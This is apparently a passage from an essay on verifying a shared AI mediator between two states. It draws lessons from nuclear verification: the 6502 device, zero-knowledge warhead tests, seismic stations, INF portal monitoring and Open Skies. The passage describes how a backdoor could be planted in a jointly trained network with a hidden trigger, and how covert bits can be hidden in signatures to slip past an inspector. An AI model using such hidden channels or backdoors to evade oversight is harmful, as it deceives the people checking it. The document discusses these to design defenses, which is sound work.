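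One measuring device is built around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors that ran early home computers and arcade games. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its entire circuit and built a large working copy from separate transistors. An inspector could compare a 6502 with the known circuit one transistor at a time.

Kütt and Glaser also rely on the chip's age. It is hard to believe that someone in the 1970s hid a flaw in a games processor to defeat a warhead inspection decades later, and that no one has noticed the flaw since. A and B can use the same reasoning if they choose a starting model released before their negotiations began. The reasoning is much stronger for the 6502, though, because users have studied the chip for forty years and its makers had no idea that anyone would use it to settle disputes between states.

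Their prototype is an Apple IIe computer connected to an ordinary radiation detector. It doesn't check for properties such as mass. It compares each object with a template, a stored measurement of a reference object that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes.
2. The computer sorts them by energy into 12 broad bins.
3. It compares the count *M* in each bin with the template's count *T* and adds up the differences:

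χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

If the template has 10,000 counts in one bin and the object has 10,300, that bin adds 300²/10,000 = 9 to the total. The object passes if its total is below a limit the parties negotiated. Kütt and Glaser set the limit at 100 for their trial. They measured a cobalt source 150 times, then added a weak caesium source and measured both together another 150 times. The totals for the two groups were clearly separate.

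The program takes up about 4,000 bytes, so a patient inspector could read all of it. The designs are public, and Princeton Engineering puts the cost at about $250.

The old chip doesn't remove every doubt, because the prototype also needs two newly designed cards, one with a ready-made power supply and one with a chip that turns the detector's pulses into numbers. Someone could tamper with these parts, or make a modern chip and label it as a 6502. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways of confirming a chip's age. The parties also have to store the template, which is secret, and Kütt and Glaser considered putting it on punched cards.

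### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted a test that would never record the secret. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* explains their idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that both hold the same number of marbles without telling him the number.

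1. Alice prepares ten pairs of buckets. She puts the same large random number of marbles in both buckets of a pair, and uses a different number for each pair.
2. Bob picks nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match.
3. Alice pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair.
4. Bob counts the marbles in both buckets. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number.

If the last pair started with 5,120 marbles in each bucket and each bag held 37, Bob counts 5,157 twice. He doesn't know that the buckets started with 5,120, so he can't work out that each bag held 37. Alice could cheat by preparing one unequal pair, but Bob would leave that pair for last only one time in ten, the same odds as with the ten detectors.

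With warheads, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and hits a grid of detectors, which would normally produce something like an X-ray picture. To hide the picture, the host preloads each detector with an agreed total minus the count it expects from a genuine warhead. If the total is 5,000 and a genuine warhead lets 1,800 neutrons through to one detector, the host preloads that detector with 3,200. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 5,000, so the inspector sees a blank picture. If someone has removed plutonium and 2,100 neutrons get through, that detector shows 5,300. Chance would usually move the total by only about √5,000, or 71, so a difference of 300 stands out.

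A host with a fake warhead could load a grid to match the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two grids, and the inspector decides at the last moment which goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object under test. A grid that matches the fake will be behind the wrong object half the time, so the host has a 50% chance of getting through one round and about a 3% chance of getting through five. *Zero-Knowledge Verification* (Glaser, 2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 95% after five rounds.

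In their simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a working demonstration, which confirmed that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. The detectors recorded neutrons as visible bubbles, so they had no electronics to corrupt.

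In practice, the method could leak the secret. In Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles*, Glaser asked whether an inspector might be able to tell fresh bubbles from those the host had loaded. If so, the picture would no longer be hidden. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the idea for Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons, and found that an honest host could also reveal part of its design by mistake. If the object is slightly out of line with the grid, its edges show up. If the beam stops too early, the inspector sees part of what the host loaded.

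Their most serious objection is that the test shows only that two objects are alike. If the reference warhead is a fake, every matching fake will pass, even if all of them are empty containers. The inspectors need some other reason to believe the reference is real, such as having picked it themselves from a deployed missile, and they have to guard it from then on. But Marleau and colleagues thought the inspector's last-minute choice was valuable with any detector, because it gives the inspector some control over a measurement the host otherwise runs.

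### A neural network that inspects warheads

One recent proposal for a jointly designed detector is very similar to A and B's mediator. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) suggest replacing the reference warhead with a neural network that the host and the inspector train together. The researchers work at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, which does research for China's nuclear weapons programme.

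The host declares what nuclear material its warheads contain. Both sides then simulate a very large number of measurements on real and fake warheads, train a neural network to tell the real warheads from the fakes, and seal it. During the inspection, neutrons from the object pass through a plastic wall with 400 holes, 60% of which the host has plugged in a secret random pattern. The wall scrambles the neutron image, and the network uses the scrambled image to detect whether the object contains enough weapons-grade uranium for a chain reaction.

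Lyu and colleagues tested this only in simulation. The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the researchers still have to convince China's military that the system leaks nothing, and persuade other countries to give up their older methods.

Joint training lets both sides influence the network, and the seal prevents later changes, but it also preserves anything already hidden in the network. A host that had planted a backdoor during training could trigger it with a particular pattern of plugged holes in the wall, which the inspector isn't supposed to know. Letting the inspector choose at random from several walls prepared by the host would help, unless the host had put the trigger in all of them.

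Even so, this network would be easier to verify than a mediator. It has one task, and physics determines the correct output, so the two sides can simulate as many new cases as they like and count the network's errors.

### Applying this to the mediator

A and B gain nothing by making ten copies of the mediator's weights and inspecting nine. The copies are identical, so a backdoor in one is in all ten, and comparing fingerprints already reveals whether anyone has changed a copy. Sampling makes sense for detectors because opening one may ruin it, and because the states can't inspect one after it has measured a warhead. Inspection doesn't damage a weights file, so the states can examine the exact file they will use. Their difficulty is that they may not recognise a backdoor in it.

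Sampling does work for things that can differ from one another, such as chips, batches of training data and training steps. But it protects less well for data and steps than for detectors, because training uses all of them. Suppose one of ten items is bad and the states check only one, chosen at random. A bad detector does harm one time in ten, because the states usually draw a different one for use. A bad batch of data does harm nine times in ten, because it goes into the mediator unless they check that batch. Sampling is therefore a much better safeguard for chips than for data or training steps.

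The advice to keep things simple is harder to apply to an AI mediator. Kütt and Glaser could choose a primitive chip because their device only had to compare 12 numbers. A mediator has to read treaties, weigh conflicting evidence and explain itself in two languages, and nobody knows how to do that with 4,237 transistors or 4,000 bytes of code.

A and B can still keep the equipment around the mediator simple. Old processors might be enough for the two controllers that check each run's signatures and fingerprints, in which case the states wouldn't have to trust a modern chip's attestation for this step. An old chip would be too slow to fingerprint the weights itself. At 1,000 bytes a second, a 14-gigabyte model would take more than five months. Each state would have to compute the fingerprint on its own modern computer and give the result to the old chip to compare, which takes almost no time.

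The problem of the reference warhead also has a close counterpart in verifying the mediator. A and B can prove that the mediator in use matches the one they trained, just as inspectors can show that one warhead matches another, but neither comparison shows that the original was sound. Inspectors can reduce this risk by taking their reference from a missile that the host was relying on for its defence, since a host is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. A and B have no starting model that anyone has relied on for anything as important.

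## Monitoring stations, factory gates and aircraft shared by rivals

Britain and Norway were allies testing a prototype, but the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, had to consider relying on instruments that an adversary had built or could access. They planned seismic stations on each other's soil, put inspectors at the gates of each other's missile factories and flew planes with cameras over each other's territory.

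### Seismic stations for a test ban

In June 1978, during talks on banning all nuclear tests, the United States proposed 15 seismic stations inside the Soviet Union to listen for underground explosions. *CTB Negotiations*, a confidential UK government draft paper, records that the Americans were developing the prototype. The Soviets wanted to start with their own existing stations and add better equipment with authenticated data later, and the Americans and British agreed. But the three governments suspended the talks in 1980, according to *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, so the proposed stations were not installed.

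Protecting the seismometers themselves was fairly easy. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, describes seismometers in a steel tube at the bottom of a drill hole filled with concrete. Anyone who tried to dig one out would shake it, and its readings would show the shaking.

The data was harder to protect, since it had to leave through the host's territory. *Remote Monitoring Architecture* (Campbell, Crall and Snyder, 1997) describes a monitoring state that wants to be sure it receives all the seismic data and a host that wants to be sure nothing else gets out. If the station encrypted its readings, the host couldn't tell whether the station was also reporting on troop movements. If the station sent them unencrypted, the host could replace the record of an explosion with that of a quiet day.

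Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on this problem for years. The scheme described by Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, uses one key to encrypt and a different key to decrypt:

1. The station takes a reading of, say, 48 bits, adds 16 zeros and encrypts the result with a secret key.
2. The host has only the decryption key. It decrypts the message, confirms that it contains nothing but the reading and the zeros, and forwards the encrypted version.
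3. The monitoring state decrypts the message too, and accepts it only if it ends in 16 zeros.

The host can read every message but can't forge one. If it made up an encrypted message at random, the decrypted text would end in 16 zeros only once in 65,536 attempts. An older cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, would not work as well, because a host that could read the messages could also forge them. The monitoring state would have to withhold the key until each message had gone through, and the host would have to trust the monitoring state until then.

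### The hidden channel

Simmons realised that a message could carry a secret even if its decrypted contents were innocent. Suppose the monitoring state supplies the cipher and secretly gives it two encryption keys instead of one. A reading encrypted with either key decrypts to the same text, so the host sees nothing wrong. But the monitoring state, which knows both keys, can re-encrypt the reading with each key and see which result matches the message it received. If the first key stands for 0 and the second for 1, each encrypted reading carries one hidden bit.

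The monitoring state loses little protection against forgery. Twice as many encrypted messages are now acceptable, so a random forgery passes once in 32,768 attempts instead of once in 65,536. Under reasonable assumptions, detecting the channel would be as hard for the host as breaking the cipher.

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a related American plan of 1978. The United States wanted to show the Soviets how many of its 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles without revealing which ones. A sensor in each silo would sign a single bit, meaning "missile" or "no missile". According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the Soviets would have built the part that did the signing. Ten hidden bits would have been enough to identify a silo, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and the Soviets could then have targeted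 the silos that held missiles.

The National Security Agency reportedly thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the silo plan because of its cost, according to Simmons. The blogger admits to not understanding how the original attack worked, so Simmons's two-key example is a better guide to the mechanism.

Later signature schemes gave a dishonest signer more room to hide information. Many use a fresh random number for each signature, so one message has many valid signatures. The signer can try random numbers until ten chosen bits of the signature encode the silo's number, which takes about 1,000 attempts.

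If the recipient knows the signer's secret key, the signer doesn't need trial and error. In a scheme by Taher ElGamal, the signature on a message *m* is a pair of numbers *x* and *y* that satisfy

*m* = *ux* + *ry*

Here *u* is the secret key, *r* is the random number, and a public rule turns *r* into *x*. The equation ignores multiples of a known number. In a toy version that ignores multiples of 10, only the last digit counts. Suppose the message is 1, the secret key is 3, and the signer wants to hide the number 9. The signer uses 9 as the "random" number, which gives *x* = 6 and *y* = 7, because 3×6 + 9×7 = 81 ends in 1. A recipient who knows the key looks for the digit *r* that makes 18 + 7*r* end in 1, and finds 9. Everyone else sees a valid signature. With full-sized numbers, the hidden message can be as long as the open one.

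### Joint control of the keys

The textbook's remedy for the hidden channel is a signature method that gives the signer no choice of signature. RSA, a widely used method, can work without a random number, so each message has only one valid signature.

The designers still had to decide who should hold the keys. If the monitoring state held them alone, it could forge evidence of a test, and the host could dismiss genuine evidence as a forgery. Either state might also disown a signed message by claiming that the official responsible had defected. The designers therefore wanted the station to generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it. To guard against hidden functions, one side could build several stations and let the other dismantle a sample, much as with the ten detectors.

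In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons later proposed linking two or more authentication channels, each supplied by a different party. Nobody could forge a reading undetected without the help of all the parties, so each needed to trust only the part it had supplied. No data had to stay secret from anyone, and an outside arbiter could check the evidence. Simmons called this a complete technical solution, but it detects only tampering with the data and assumes that the sensor took a true reading.

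The hidden channel could appear in A and B's guarded room. After a mediation, a computer from each state re-runs the session there, so B's computer reads A's confidential submission. Suppose it then signs its verdict, "match" or "no match", with a method that uses random numbers. The smallest share that A would accept, as a whole percentage, fits into seven bits. B's computer could sign the verdict repeatedly with different random numbers until the signature contained those bits, which would take about 128 attempts. A would not notice, even though it inspected every bit that left the room. The agreement should therefore require a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each verdict. More generally, a safeguard that one side supplies can carry that side's hidden messages, so both states should examine the seals, signatures and alarms as closely as they examine the mediator.

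### Factory gates under the INF Treaty

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* explains that the two missiles had similar first stages, canisters and railcars. To tell them apart inside a closed canister, inspectors had to rely on the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres in the SS-25.

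Each state could station up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. They could watch the exits and patrol the fence but couldn't go inside. The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II.

The inspecting state supplied the instruments, and the host examined them and helped install them. When the Soviet monitoring building and booths arrived by air, American officials inspected them at the airport. For their first measurements, the Soviet inspectors needed only a tape and a fixed rod to check whether a cargo was larger than the first stage of a Pershing II.

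At Votkinsk, the Americans wanted a much more elaborate system called CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could measure a missile's second stage through the wall of a railcar. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Soviet officials had to approve CargoScan's technical documents, then the equipment and the operating procedures. Soviet engineers laid the foundation and built the rail spur and the shielding wall.

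American inspectors could also have a canister opened eight times a year, but that would have been a weak check by itself. In a hypothetical year when 80 missiles left the plant and one was an SS-20, eight random openings would have a 10% chance of finding it. If ten were SS-20s, the chance of finding at least one would rise to 67%. This helps explain why the American government regarded the scanner as critical.

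### The dispute over the scanner

In December 1989 the two governments signed a detailed agreement on how to run the gates. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January, tested it and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to several things, including the storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules.

On 1 March 1990 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviets wouldn't let the Americans scan it. Both sides agreed to keep it in a building in the American compound, where inspectors watched it for eight days. On 9 March the Soviets said they were taking it away and would send out more railcars without scans. The American commander had photographs taken and demanded to see inside the canister, and the Soviets opened it. Two more missiles left that day after only a manual inspection.

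James Baker, the American secretary of state, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. The two governments then sent a joint team of experts, who spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that addressed the Soviet concerns without weakening the scanner. It was in use by the end of March.

The experts could settle the dispute quickly because it concerned tape and procedures, not the scanner's accuracy. A and B can avoid a similar dispute by agreeing before the first case on who keeps the session's records, for how long, and who may read them. But they have no good substitute for opening the canister, because neither can re-run a session outside the guarded room.

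The gate inspections lasted the full 13 years, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the State Department accused Russia every year from 2014 to 2018 of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. The treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew. The inspections had ended long before the accusations, and they could only have detected a missile that left through the inspected gate.

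### Certifying aircraft for Open Skies

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, lets its members fly observation aircraft over one another's entire territory. A state gives at least 72 hours' notice of a flight, and the host may change the route only for safety, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Open Skies Treaty* (2017). If the host chooses to provide the plane, the observing state has the right to have its own people on board, according to the treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Open Skies Treaty*. Both states receive the images (BITS, 2018), so if one doctors them, the other has a copy to compare.

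The observed state has to know that the cameras don't record more detail than the treaty allows. The treaty permits photographs that show details down to 30 centimetres, roughly what commercial satellites offer. UNIAN's *US to review compliance of Russia's new digital sensor* quotes an American official who says a new sensor can't fly until every member agrees that it complies. Once they certify it, its owner can use it over any member's territory.

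Russia's Tu-214ON went through this process in 2018. In the first stage, in May, inspectors examined the aircraft, its digital cameras and the ground equipment for processing images. They also joined four demonstration flights over an optical test site, according to Shephard Media's *Russia begins Tu-214ON certification* (2018). Pictures of a test site show what a camera can resolve, so nobody has to rely on the manufacturer's figures. In September, 72 experts came to Russia for the final stage, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Refuses To Allow New Russian Planes To Fly Open Skies Flights* (2018).

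The approval had to cover the sensors as well as the plane. The Aviationist's *With Moscow Leaving Open Skies Treaty, Russia’s Tu-214ON Flies New Domestic Observation* (2021) describes an aircraft built to take different sensor packages, including a radar with a range of 50 kilometres over land. For its first treaty flights, it carried the same digital camera as older Russian planes. Similarly, A and B have to approve the mediator's prompt and tools as well as its weights.

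### How the treaty declined

Twenty-two members of the Open Skies Treaty signed the certificate for Russia's Tu-214ON aircraft, but the head of the American delegation refused without giving a reason. The Moscow Times reported this in *U.S. Denies Russian Plane Permission for Reconnaissance Flights, Official Says* (2018), citing the Russian military's newspaper. One refusal was enough to block the aircraft. American officials had worried for years about its digital and infrared cameras and its radar, but *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) reports that they agreed to approve it only days later. It seems unlikely that they learned anything new about the cameras in that time.

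Disputes unrelated to the equipment also disrupted the treaty. According to BITS (2019), a quarrel between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus's application to join paralysed the treaty's commission from January 2011 to July 2012. In 2018 a dispute between Georgia and Russia over Russian flights stopped normal flights for everyone. They were due to resume in 2019, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight* (2019) describes continuing American complaints about Russian compliance and doubts about the treaty's value. The United States left in November 2020. By March 2021 Russia was also leaving, and was flying its Tu-214ON around Crimea on a mission of its own.

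A and B also give each other a veto over changes to their shared system. They could require a state that vetoes a change to name the agreed test that the mediator failed, so that the other state can repeat the test. If the Open Skies members had followed such a rule, the American delegation would have had to either sign or give a technical reason for refusing. But a state that no longer wants the mediator can still withdraw from the whole agreement.

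### The mediator beside the three cases

| | Seismic stations (planned) | INF factory gates | Open Skies | River mediator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who built it** | Mainly the monitoring state | The inspecting state supplied instruments; the host did much of the construction | The state that supplied the aircraft | The trainer, to a joint specification |
| **Who could open it** | Both states before sealing, and sample copies afterwards | The host examined equipment before use | Experts from any member, during certification | Both states can examine the weights and the server |
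| **Who held the data** | The monitoring state; the host could read every message | The inspectors; the host objected to how they stored it | Both the observing and the observed state | The guarded room; both states see only the proposal |
| **What happened on suspicion** | Random challenge inspections | Photographs, an opened canister, then talks between governments | Refusal to certify, or a dispute in the commission | A re-run, a suspension or retraining |
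| **What else could measure the same thing** | Seismometers in other countries | A tape measure, or a look inside | Satellites | Nothing, for fairness |

A and B's plan to do their own inspections has many precedents. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that agreements between two states used the states' own inspectors 95% of the time. Some of these treaties, including the INF Treaty, also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and other independent means of monitoring. A government that doubted the shared equipment could therefore compare the results with those from its own equipment.

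That comparison was possible because the shared instruments measured something physical. A large enough explosion sends waves to seismometers around the world, whoever owns them. An X-ray and a tape measure both show that a missile's second stage is 2.87 metres long, and a satellite can photograph the same airfield as a plane. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspecting AI often requires a different kind of judgement, such as whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present.

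The river's flow can also be measured, but this helps only after the mediation. If both states accept a 52% share for A, they can put gauges at the border to check whether A takes 52%. The gauges can't show whether 52% was the right share, so if A suspects the mediator of favouring B, A must argue from the principles and test cases the two states wrote together.
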